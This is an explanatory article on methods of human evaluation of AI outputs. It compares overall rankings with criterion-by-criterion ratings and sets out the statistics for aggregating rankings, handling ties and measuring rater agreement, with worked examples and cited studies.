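# Ranking AI outputs overall or rating them criterion by criterion: what each method of human evaluation reveals

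## What raters are asked to do, and what the answers record

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as a summary, translation, legal memo or poster. A program can check a sum or test whether code works, but a summary has no answer key, and two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common. For such work, developers rely on people's opinions, which they collect as preferences between outputs, scores on a scale, or points on a rubric (a written list of criteria with points for each). *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes these human judgments as the reference standard for nuance and fit to context, but also as slow, costly and hard to reproduce, because raters disagree.

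The cheaper option is an LLM judge, a language model that takes the human rater's place. The judge itself still has to be checked, usually by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues that a judge needs this check against physicians before anyone uses it to compare medical models at scale.

The results of such checks vary with the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained an automated grader for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite this small gap, the paper still recommends human comparison, which took over an hour per comparison. The gap was wider in *TASTE*, where Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two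 AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

It also matters which humans do the checking. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared an LLM judge's scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries with existing scores from two panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The crowdworkers agreed with one another well enough to show that they weren't clicking at random, but they were responding to something else. A claim that a judge agrees with humans therefore means little unless we know who the humans were and what question they answered.

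### Two choices that look like one

A ranking orders outputs from best to worst. A ranking of only two outputs is a pairwise preference. A rating scores a single output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or thumbs up/thumbs down. A criterion is one named aspect of quality, such as accuracy or coherence, that the rater judges separately.

A tie is a judgment that two outputs are equal. Raters can declare one, or imply one by giving both outputs the same score. A forced ranking forbids ties, so the rater has to put one output above the other even if she sees no difference between them. A preference scale with an even number of points also forces a choice, because it has no midpoint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human preferences, gives the example of an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference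 for the other.

The phrase "ranking versus rating" combines two decisions, because in practice "ranking" tends to mean an overall verdict and "rating" tends to mean scores on several criteria. For computer-generated text, Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, separated what a rater judges (the criterion) from whether she judges it in absolute terms or relative to other outputs (the mode). Any criterion can go with either mode, so *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for reporting experiments, has a separate question for the mode.

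Crossing the two decisions gives four cells:

| | Overall judgment | Criterion by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparative** (outputs against each other) | "Which is better?" Records an order. Loses the distances and the reasons. | "Which is clearer?" Records an order for each aspect. Loses the distances, and how much each aspect matters. |
| **Absolute** (each output against a scale) | "How good is this, from 1 to 5?" Records a level. Loses the reasons, and depends on how the rater uses the scale. | "How clear is this, from 1 to 5?" Records a level for each aspect. Loses how much each aspect matters, and depends on how the rater uses the scale. |

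Whether a method is a comparison or a rating depends on the answer the rater gives. A five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" produces a number, but it is still a comparison. A rater who sees four outputs side by side and scores each from 1 to 5 is rating them, although seeing the other outputs may well influence her scores.

Each study in the later sections falls into one or more of these cells. A study that compares overall rankings with criterion scores uses diagonally opposite cells, which differ in two ways, and either could explain a difference in the results.

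### What each cell keeps

In GDPval, experts saw a request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked them. An overall ranking reflects everything the expert cares about, including qualities nobody thought to list as criteria, but it doesn't record the expert's reasons. To learn the reasons, Patwardhan and colleagues had the experts write justifications, then sorted these by theme. Claude, Gemini and Grok models lost most often for failing to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Rankings also don't show how good the outputs are in absolute terms, so the best of four may still be poor.

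*Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025), a study of LLM judges, reports that comparing outputs side by side can magnify small and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style.

An example for the top right is *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic design that shares its name with the research-proposal benchmark. Professional designers compared images from four models two at a time, and their only options were "I prefer left" and "I prefer right". They answered two questions about overall preference and seven about single aspects such as typography or colour. The questions are separate because a single overall label could treat a poster that keeps the layout but gets the colours wrong the same as one that follows the brief but has bad typography. But each question had its own batch of 80 prompts, so the dataset doesn't record how a given designer weighed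 typography against colour on the same poster.

The scores in the bottom row also record an absolute level, so a 2 for accuracy means something even when there is only one output. For this reason, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, list decisions that depend on a threshold among the uses of ratings. They also list two weaknesses of ratings, which are that raters apply scales inconsistently and that top scores saturate, leaving the best items tied at the maximum. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that even on the simplest scale, one evaluator's thumbs-up may not mean the same as another's, whereas "this one over that one" is unambiguous.

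This effect can be large. Zhu and colleagues also had the designers rate "hallucination" in images, meaning content that departed from the prompt, as none, minor or major. One designer chose "major" for 3% of images and another for 26%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the spread to designers' different thresholds, not to disagreement about which images were bad.

Scores on separate criteria come closest to showing raters' reasons, provided the raters keep the criteria apart. Often they only partly do, because a good or bad general impression affects every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the summary data that Narayanan used, crowdworkers' scores on four criteria had an average correlation of 0.54 with each other, and experts' scores had one of 0.44. Four scores may therefore contain much less than four separate pieces of information.

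### An example with three experts

Suppose three experts read four outputs, A, B, C and D. They rank the outputs overall, without ties, and score each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for clarity. The numbers are invented, and each pair of scores lists accuracy before clarity.

| | Forced ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A B C D | 5, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Expert 2 | A C B D | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
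| Expert 3 | B A C D | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 3 |

From the rankings alone, A looks best, with two first places and a second, and everyone ranks D last. The rankings don't show how far behind D is or what is wrong with it. The scores add some of this detail. Averaged over the experts, A leads on accuracy with 4.7 and B leads on clarity with 4.0, so someone who cares mostly about clear writing might pick B.

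Expert 2 gives a total of 7 points out of 10 to A, that expert's favourite, while Expert 3 gives the same total to D, that expert's least favourite. Expert 2 is a harsher marker, so a 7 does not represent a fixed amount of quality.

One way around this is to discard the levels and turn each expert's scores into ranks, but the scores contain ties. On accuracy, Expert 1 gives B and C the same 4, so they share second and third place, and the usual convention gives each a rank of 2.5. Expert 3 gives B, C and D the same 4, and all three get a rank of 3. Four outputs make six pairs per expert, or 18 across the three experts. Five of the 18 are tied on accuracy and five on clarity. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) explains ties in terms of thresholds. A rater's scores put two items in order only if one of the rater's cut-off points falls between them. Expert 3 has no accuracy cut-off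 between B, C and D, but may still think one is more accurate than another.

Adding the two scores removes all but two of the ties. Expert 2 gives B and C 6 points each but, in the forced ranking, puts C higher, the more accurate of the two. Expert 3 gives A and B 9 points each but puts B higher, the clearer of the two. The forced rankings don't show whether the experts weighed the criteria differently, which the sum would miss, or saw no difference and guessed because they had to choose.

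### Where the two methods come from

Measuring by comparison goes back to psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone set out to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. The experimenter names an attribute, which can be as narrow as weight or as broad as excellence. An observer then compares the specimens two at a time and decides which has more of that attribute. Thurstone's basic method allowed no "equal" answers.

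The same observer will not always give the same answer about the same pair, because the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone's idea was to use this inconsistency as a ruler. If one specimen wins about half the time, the two must be close together, and if it wins nearly always they must be far apart. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that impressions of every specimen vary independently and by the same amount, the distance between two specimens is

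S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, and x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve where the area below it equals the share of comparisons that the first specimen wins. The unit of distance is the spread of impressions of a single specimen. The factor of 1.414 (the square root of 2) is needed because each comparison involves two varying impressions. A specimen that wins 50% of the time is at distance 0, one that wins 76% is about one unit ahead, and one that wins 92% is about two.

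Preferences alone can therefore yield distances, if there are enough of them. Thurstone extended the law to groups in which each judge compares each pair once, as long as the group is not split by prejudices about particular features. Three experts are too few for this method. A beats B in two of the three rankings above, which gives a distance of 0.6 units, but the sign would reverse if one of those two experts switched to B. D loses every comparison, so the formula puts it infinitely far behind.

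Rating scales became the most common way for people to assess computer-generated text. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (2010), Anja Belz and Eric Kow tested whether this was a good choice with three pairs of experiments, reusing some earlier results. In one experiment of each pair, raters scored one text at a time on a scale. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. They did not have to prefer either text, because they could leave the slider in the middle and tick a box to confirm it.

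The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, short phrases picking out one item from a grid of pictures, and Wikipedia introductions in which a system had chosen how to refer to people. Raters always judged clarity and fluency separately (under slightly varying names), so both halves belong in the right-hand column of the two-by-two table, in different rows.

In the results below, the first figure in each cell is for rating scales and the second for preferences. "Systems told apart" counts the pairs of systems with a statistically significant difference. Agreement is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike the raters' orderings are.

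| Texts | Trials | Criterion | Systems told apart | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 300, 300 | Clarity | 19, 26 of 45 | 0.54, 0.72 |
| | | Fluency | 27, 24 of 45 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Forecasts | 484, 1,210 | Clarity | 24, 34 of 55 | 0.50, 0.63 |
| | | Fluency | 23, 32 of 55 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Picture phrases | 896, 3,136 | Clarity | 7, 19 of 28 | 0.47, 0.57 |
| | | Fluency | 15, 22 of 28 | 0.68, 0.65 |

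Preferences do better on clarity in every pair of experiments. For fluency, the agreement figures hardly differ. The counts of systems told apart call for some caution, because the preference halves of the second and third pairs had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many trials, and more data will reveal more differences with any method. Belz and Kow note that raters make relative judgments much faster, which offsets part of the extra work. The Wikipedia pair had equal numbers of trials, and there preferences did clearly better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. Belz and Kow suspect that the fluency loss arose partly because that experiment compared systems only with the human-written original, not with each other.

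The Wikipedia figures also show how a rating scale can mislead. The systems differed less in clarity than in fluency when raters scored them, but by nearly the same amount when raters gave preferences. Raters probably found clarity hard to put a number on.

In the rating half of the picture-phrase study, raters used a slider with no numbers on it, and they used it in very different ways. For clarity, differences between raters explained about twice as much of the variation in scores as differences between systems. Raters' fluency scores also varied widely, but their orderings agreed about as well as those in the preference half. They mostly agreed on the order even though they disagreed on how high the scores should be, much as Experts 2 and 3 do over a score of 7. In the preference half, the individual rater had almost no influence.

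Most later work has also favored comparisons over ratings. Fageot and colleagues know of only one published paper that argues for ratings, by Wang and Shah in 2019. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* points out that Wang and Shah's argument depends on continuous scales, on which two outputs rarely get the same score. Most raters choose from only five options, which makes ties more likely.

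## From individual rankings to an order of systems

People usually rank outputs to find out which system is better, but one output per system is weak evidence. Researchers therefore average rankings over many prompts to get a system-level comparison. Comparing single outputs is an instance-level comparison. The arithmetic is much the same for one prompt as for a hundred, so the three experts' rankings of A, B, C and D can illustrate it if we suppose that each output came from a different system.

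### Mean ranks and the Friedman test

The simplest summary is the mean rank, where 1 is best.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Rank sum | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.00 |

The order is A, B, C, D. But a mean rank depends on which other outputs are in the set. Without C, B's mean rank would improve to 1.67 while A's would stay at 1.33. The gap between them would halve, although no expert had changed her opinion of either. Mean ranks from studies that include different systems are therefore not comparable.

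Three experts who ordered the outputs at random could also have produced a table like this one. To find out how likely that is, analysts often use a test that the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937. If the experts had no preferences in common, each rank sum should be somewhere near 7.5. The Friedman statistic adds up the squared distances from that value and scales the total:

Q = 12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × Σ (R − n(k + 1)/2)²

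Here n is the number of raters, k is the number of outputs and R is an output's rank sum. In the example the distances are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and their squares add up to 35. Q is therefore 12/60 × 35 = 7.0. (Kendall's W is a rescaled version of the same statistic.)

The next step is to turn Q into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rankings were random. The usual shortcut is the chi-square distribution, which gives about 0.07. Counting every possible combination of rankings gives the exact value. Each expert can order four outputs in 24 ways, so three experts can produce 24³ = 13,824 combinations, all equally likely under random ordering. About 5.4% of these have a Q of 7.0 or more, so the exact p-value is about 0.054.

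The shortcut is accurate only for large panels. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, point out that most applications of the Friedman test involve small samples, where approximate p-values can lead to wrong conclusions in either direction. The error can be much larger than in the example. If all three experts had given the same ranking, Q would be 9 and the shortcut would give a p-value of about 0.03, while the exact figure is 24 in 13,824, or 0.0017. There is little reason to use the shortcut for small panels, since software can do the counting and López-Vázquez, Tasistro and Hochsztain (2021) published the results in *Exact tables for the Friedman rank test*.

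Counting the possible rankings also shows when a panel is too small to produce a statistically significant result. Two raters who order three outputs at random will agree completely one time in six, so even complete agreement between them is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

A significant Friedman test shows only that some difference exists. Eisinga and colleagues worked out the exact distribution of the difference between two rank sums, which can be used to find out which systems differ. In the example, A and D are 8 points apart. Under random ordering, a gap at least that large has a probability of 14 in 1,728, or 0.008. Because testing six pairs gives six chances of a false alarm, a cautious analyst multiplies this by six and gets 0.049. The usual normal approximation gives 0.068 after the same correction, which is above the 0.05 threshold. No other pair comes close to significance.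 The experts' rankings show, just barely, that A is better than D, but leave the order of A, B and C open.

### Strength scores

Mean ranks need every rater to rank the same set. When raters see different pairs or subsets, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had found it in 1929). Each item has one positive number, its strength, and the probability that A beats B is

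P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths. An item with twice the strength of another should win two times out of three. Only the ratios matter, so multiplying every strength by ten changes nothing. The model is a close relative of Thurstone's law, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

To fit the model, a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Among the systems other than D, A beat B 2–1, A beat C 3–0 and B beat C 2–1. The best-fitting strengths are about 3.1 for A, 1 for B and 0.32 for C. With these strengths, A should beat B 76% of the time and C 91% of the time. C never beat A, but it beat B once, and B beat A once. In the model, these two results are indirect evidence that C could beat A.

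For whole rankings, the matching model is Plackett-Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on:

P(A, B, C, D) = a/(a + b + c + d) × b/(b + c + d) × c/(c + d)

With strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the probability of this ranking is 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or 13%, compared with 4% if the rater ordered the outputs at random. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

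Putting D back causes the same trouble here as in Thurstone's formula, because D lost all nine of its comparisons. Whatever strength we give D, a lower one makes those losses more probable, so the best fit is a strength of zero. Plackett-Luce has the same problem, because D came last in every ranking. According to *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018), when there are no ties, the fit works only if we can get from any item to any other through a chain of wins. C can reach A through B, but no chain starts at D. This happens often with small panels, since a clearly bad system will lose every time. It can also happen with a lot of data. Turner and colleagues cite the 2002 NASCAR season, in which four drivers came last in every race they entered. An earlier analysis left them out.

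The other solution is to add a little artificial data. Turner and colleagues' software adds an imaginary item of fixed strength and, by default, gives every real item half a win and half a loss against it. This acts as a prior, a mild starting assumption that all the items are equally strong. If the imaginary item has a strength of 1, a Bradley-Terry fit to the example's 18 pairs gives strengths of 4.8 for A, 1.9 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.08 for D. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) achieves a similar effect by adding a penalty to the fit.

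The repair gives D a score, but that score comes largely from the prior. With the default weight, D has about a 9% chance of beating C. If we cut the artificial wins and losses from a half to a tenth, that chance falls to about 2%. The data show only that D is worst, so a leaderboard that prints a precise score for D should list the prior used to produce it.

### What to do with ties

Forced rankings contain no ties, but many other datasets are full of them, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no place for them. An analyst can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for both sides, or use a model that includes them. The best-known model of this kind is the one that R. R. Davidson proposed in 1970. For two items with strengths x and y,

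P(X wins) = x / (x + y + δ√(xy))

P(tie) = δ√(xy) / (x + y + δ√(xy))

The extra number δ (delta) controls how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that two equally strong items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and that ties become rarer as the strengths move apart. When δ is 1, equally strong items tie a third of the time, and items with strengths of 4 and 1 tie 29% of the time. If there is a winner, each item's odds of being the winner are the same as in Bradley-Terry.

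Suppose that X wins 40 comparisons against Y, loses 20 and ties 40. These numbers are also invented.

| Treatment of ties | Strength of X relative to Y | X's share of wins, if there is a winner | Predicted share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.0 | 67% | None |
| Half a win each | 1.5 | 60% | None |
| Davidson | 2.0 | 67% | 40% |

Counting ties as half wins brings the estimated strengths of the two systems closer together. With only two systems, dropping ties gives the same ratio of strengths as Davidson's model. With more systems, the two methods can differ, because Davidson's model credits a weak system for tying with a strong one, while dropping ties does not.

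If only the order matters, the choice between counting ties as half wins and using Davidson's model often makes no difference. Firth and colleagues note that when every item is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model always gives the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half wins also gives that order. Dropping ties may change the order, because it leaves some pairs with more comparisons than others.

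Recent work is divided on how best to treat ties. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents from head-to-head battles, counts a tie as half a win for each agent. It calls this the standard approximation, but recommends a tie parameter where ties are frequent enough to estimate one. Users can also choose "both unacceptable", which *CoArena* counts as a tie in the ranking but stores under its own label because an ordinary tie would hide that judgment about quality. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks language models with both half wins and Davidson's model.

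Davidson's model doesn't always fit well. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared it with three simpler rules on results from machine-learning algorithms, where a tie meant a difference too small to matter. Surprisingly, Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than all three, although it was the only one designed for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With a single tie parameter for all pairs, the model's errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots reduced these errors about a hundredfold.

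Davidson's model treats a draw as a sign that two systems are close in strength, and that assumption may be the problem. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested it on three sets of arena votes, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. They updated the systems' scores after each vote and used the new scores to predict the next one. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions slightly, by a relative 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, even though the votes to predict still included draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

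Tang and colleagues also had a language model label 3,000 of the users' questions. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' scores hardly affected how often they drew. This makes sense, because a mediocre chatbot will tie with an excellent one if someone asks for 7 times 8. An expert's tie between two long legal memos may well mean something else, so the finding isn't enough to decide how to treat ties from a panel. It is safest to run the analysis both with and without ties. If the order of the systems changes, the data were too weak to establish it.

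### When majorities go round in a circle

Every method so far produces a single order, even when the group doesn't have one. Suppose that three raters rank three outputs like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No output is best, because for each one, a majority prefers another. Each rater is consistent, but one might care most about accuracy, another about clarity and the third about brevity.

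The summaries do not show this cycle. All three mean ranks are 2, the Friedman statistic is 0, and Bradley-Terry gives all three outputs the same strength and predicts that every pair will split evenly, although every pair splits 2–1. More data of the same kind would not help, because no set of strengths can represent a cycle. Ameli and colleagues explain that these models assume a form of transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

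Chance alone can produce a cycle in a small panel. If three raters each rank three outputs at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or one in 18. A cycle that persists over many prompts suggests that the raters want different things, and scores on separate criteria might show what those things are. A table of wins and losses for each pair is enough to find cycles. The running example has none, since A beats B, B beats C and all three beat D.

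### Eighteen pairs are not eighteen votes

The six pairs in a ranking of four outputs are not six independent votes, because an expert who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, only 24 of which are possible rankings.

Ignoring this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. D lost all nine of its comparisons. If these were independent coin tosses, the probability of losing all nine would be 1 in 512. But the comparisons come from only three rankings, one per expert, and the probability of coming last in all three at random is 1 in 64, which is eight times higher.

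The Friedman test avoids this mistake because it shuffles whole rankings. Eisinga and colleagues note that it requires independence between raters, but not between the ranks one rater gives. Plackett-Luce also treats the ranking as a unit, and multiplies the probabilities of three choices rather than six comparisons. Turner and colleagues describe a version of Bradley-Terry that considers all the pairs in a ranking together and allows only combinations that form a possible order.

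Even whole rankings are not always independent. If three experts each rank the outputs for 20 prompts, they produce 60 rankings, but an expert who likes short answers will like them on every prompt. The quirks of a prompt's outputs also affect all three experts' rankings of them. For a similar reason, when several people judge the same battle in *CoArena*, the model counts their consensus once. Otherwise, a battle that three people judged to measure noise would have three times the weight of the others.

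The usual way to put a margin of error on a ranking is the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the data at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the order, and does this a thousand times or more to see how much the order moves. The draws should consist of whole raters and whole prompts. A rater who comes up twice brings all her rankings twice, and a prompt that comes up twice brings everything anyone said about it. Redrawing raters shows what might have changed with another panel, and redrawing prompts shows what might have changed with another set of tasks. If the analyst redraws single pairs instead, the margins come out too narrow. (For ratings, mixed-effects models deal with the same problem by estimating the variation between raters and between prompts directly.)

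With three experts, a bootstrap has only 27 equally likely samples, so we can list them all. A ranks ahead of B in 20, B ranks ahead of A in 4, and they tie in 3. D is last in all 27. This doesn't prove that D would be last with every panel, because the bootstrap only reuses these three experts, who happen to agree about D, and can't show how much other experts would disagree.

### When comparing beats scoring

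This machinery recovers distances that raters could have reported directly by giving scores. A score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, while a comparison has two possible answers and so provides at most one bit of information. Scores can also be turned into comparisons, but not the other way round, so scores would seem to be always at least as good.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) shows where the argument fails. The argument assumes that a person compares two things by scoring each one in her head and subtracting. If she makes fewer mistakes when she compares them directly, her comparisons contain information that her scores don't.

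To test this, they ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, split at random between scoring and comparing. To make the test fair, they converted the scores into comparisons and counted ties as half an error. The figures below are from a later paper by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which revised several of the earlier figures. Times are medians for the whole task.

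| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
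| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing had the lower error in six of the seven tasks. Part of the time saving probably came from workers giving fewer answers, because the comparison version presented the questions in pairs.

The tagline row, where workers considered originality, clarity and relevance, is the most relevant to judging AI outputs, and it is the only one in which comparing did worse. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those rows means how often workers disagreed with each other. In the 2014 paper, comparing did slightly better on taglines too, with an error of 29% against 31%. The experiments are therefore good evidence for comparing circles and piano notes, but weak evidence for comparing pieces of writing.

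Fewer errors per answer are not enough if each answer also contains less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how the two effects trade off. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus random noise with variance σc². In a comparison, the rater sees the difference between two qualities plus noise with variance σ², and reports only which item seems better. With n answers spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item, using the best possible method of estimation in the worst case, is

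scoring: σc² × d/n

comparing: between b₁ × σ² × d/n and b₂ × σ² × d/n

The multipliers b₁ and b₂ depend on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise, but not on the number of items or answers. Both errors shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate. If comparing is better with a thousand answers, it is still better with a million, provided there are enough answers for the formulas to apply. This gives the noise condition:

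comparing is better if b₂ × σ² < σc²

scoring is better if b₁ × σ² > σc²

Comparing does better than scoring when its noise is low enough to make up for the information that each answer leaves out. Between the two conditions, the theory doesn't establish which method is better, and this gap is wide. With the constants in the 2014 paper, b₂ is never below 80, so the proof guarantees that comparing does better only if the noise in scores has at least nine times the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons. The 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

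The true boundary is probably much less strict. For many items of nearly equal quality, a standard large-sample calculation puts it at about σ² = 1.3 × σc². If raters compared two items by scoring each independently and subtracting, σ² would be 2 × σc² and scoring would be the better method. Comparing is better only if raters compare more accurately than that.

The model also leaves out two things that matter for panels. Its scores have no term for how harsh or lenient a rater is, so a harsh rater adds noise, although an analyst could correct for her habits. The theory also gives both methods the same number of answers, even though each comparison requires reading two memos and each score requires reading only one.

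Shah and colleagues also tried the full process with small groups. They drew five workers at random from each pool, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. A lower squared error is better. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Task | Squared error: comparing, scoring | Kendall's tau: comparing, scoring |
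|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358, 0.350 | 0.277, 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168, 0.330 | 0.547, 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444, 0.508 | 0.513, 0.304 |

Comparing gave a better order in all three tasks. Its estimates of the values were clearly better for distances, somewhat better for piano notes and about equal for spelling, where the two methods had the most similar error rates. Someone who only needs to know which system is best therefore has more reason to use comparisons than someone who needs to know how good each one is. The 2014 paper's advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise before choosing. Essays and research reports have no known answers, so the nearest substitute is to check how often raters agree with each other or with their own earlier judgments.

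Anyone who chooses comparisons still has to decide which pairs to show. The 2015 paper finds that comparing every item with every other is close to the best possible design. A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse because errors build up along it. In an experiment with 140 workers per task, the full set of pairs did best and the chain did worst, as the theory predicts. Comparing every item with one common reference also works well in theory, since the error grows no faster than with the full set. Belz and Kow used that design in their Wikipedia experiment and suspected that it made their fluency results somewhat less precise. If it did, the loss would have to come from the constant factor in the error or from something the model leaves out. A panel that ranks whole sets of outputs doesn't face this choice, because every ranking already covers all the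 pairs.

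## Measuring agreement when only a few experts judge

An output can have a mean rank of 2 because all three experts put it second, or because one put it first, one second and one third. In the second case the experts disagree, so another panel might well give a different result. An agreement coefficient expresses how much the experts agree as a single number. There are many such coefficients, and they can give values as far apart as 0.15 and 0.87 for the same judgments.

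### Agreement between rankings

For a panel's rankings, the usual coefficient is Kendall's W. It starts from the sum of squared distances in the Friedman test, which is 35 for the three experts' overall rankings. W divides this by the largest value it could have:

W = 12S / (n² × (k³ − k))

Here S is the sum of squares, n is the number of raters, and k is the number of outputs. With three raters and four outputs, S reaches its maximum of 45 when all three rankings are identical. W is therefore 35/45, or 0.78.

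We can also compare the rankings two at a time with Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Expert 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others, while Experts 2 and 3 have one of only 0.4 with each other. The average is 0.67. When there are no ties, this average follows directly from W:

mean Spearman correlation = (nW − 1) / (n − 1)

The formula also shows that W is above 0 on average even when experts rank outputs at random. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) explains that random rankings have an average Spearman correlation of 0 because every possible ranking has a reversed version with the opposite correlation. A mean correlation of 0 corresponds to a W of 1/n, so random rankings give an average W of 0.33 with three experts and 0.5 with two.

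*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, points out that a W of 0.51 is about the average for two raters ranking at random, but twice the average for four. It reports each W next to the average and the 95th percentile from 20,000 simulated sets of random rankings. The percentile matters because W varies so much by chance in small panels. Two raters who order four outputs at random will reach a W of 0.9 or more one time in six.

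W also depends on which outputs are in the set. Without D, the three experts' W falls from 0.78 to 0.44 and their mean correlation from 0.67 to 0.17. They mostly agree that D is bad, and agree much less about the rest. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had three professional translators rank five Korean versions of each of 886 passages. W was 0.74, which they call substantial. But one version had an average rank of 4.49 out of 5, while the best three were between 2.22 and 2.58, so part of the agreement here, too, probably came from spotting the worst version.

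### What forbidding ties does

Averaging the ranks of tied outputs narrows the spread of the rank sums, so W needs a correction when raters may declare ties:

W = 12S / (n² × (k³ − k) − n × Σ(t³ − t))

Each t is the number of outputs in one tied group, and the sum covers every tied group of every rater. When the experts' accuracy scores are turned into ranks, Experts 1 and 2 each have one tied pair, and each pair adds 6 to the sum. Expert 3 has a group of three, which adds 24. S is 29.5, so W is 354/432, or 0.82. Without the correction for ties, W would be 0.66.

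The correction assumes averaged ranks. Some analysts instead number tied ranks without gaps, so that 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 becomes 1, 2, 2, 3. Kim and Kim did this to make their translators' ranks comparable. Anyone who does this has to go back to averaged ranks before calculating W. Otherwise, three raters who all gave that same ranking would have a W of 0.44 instead of 1.

Suppose that all three experts think A is best, D is worst, and B and C are equally good. If they can tie B and C, their rankings are identical and W is 1. Otherwise, each expert flips a coin to decide which of the two to rank higher. All three coins land the same way a quarter of the time, and W is still 1. The rest of the time they split two to one and W is 0.91, so the average is 0.93.

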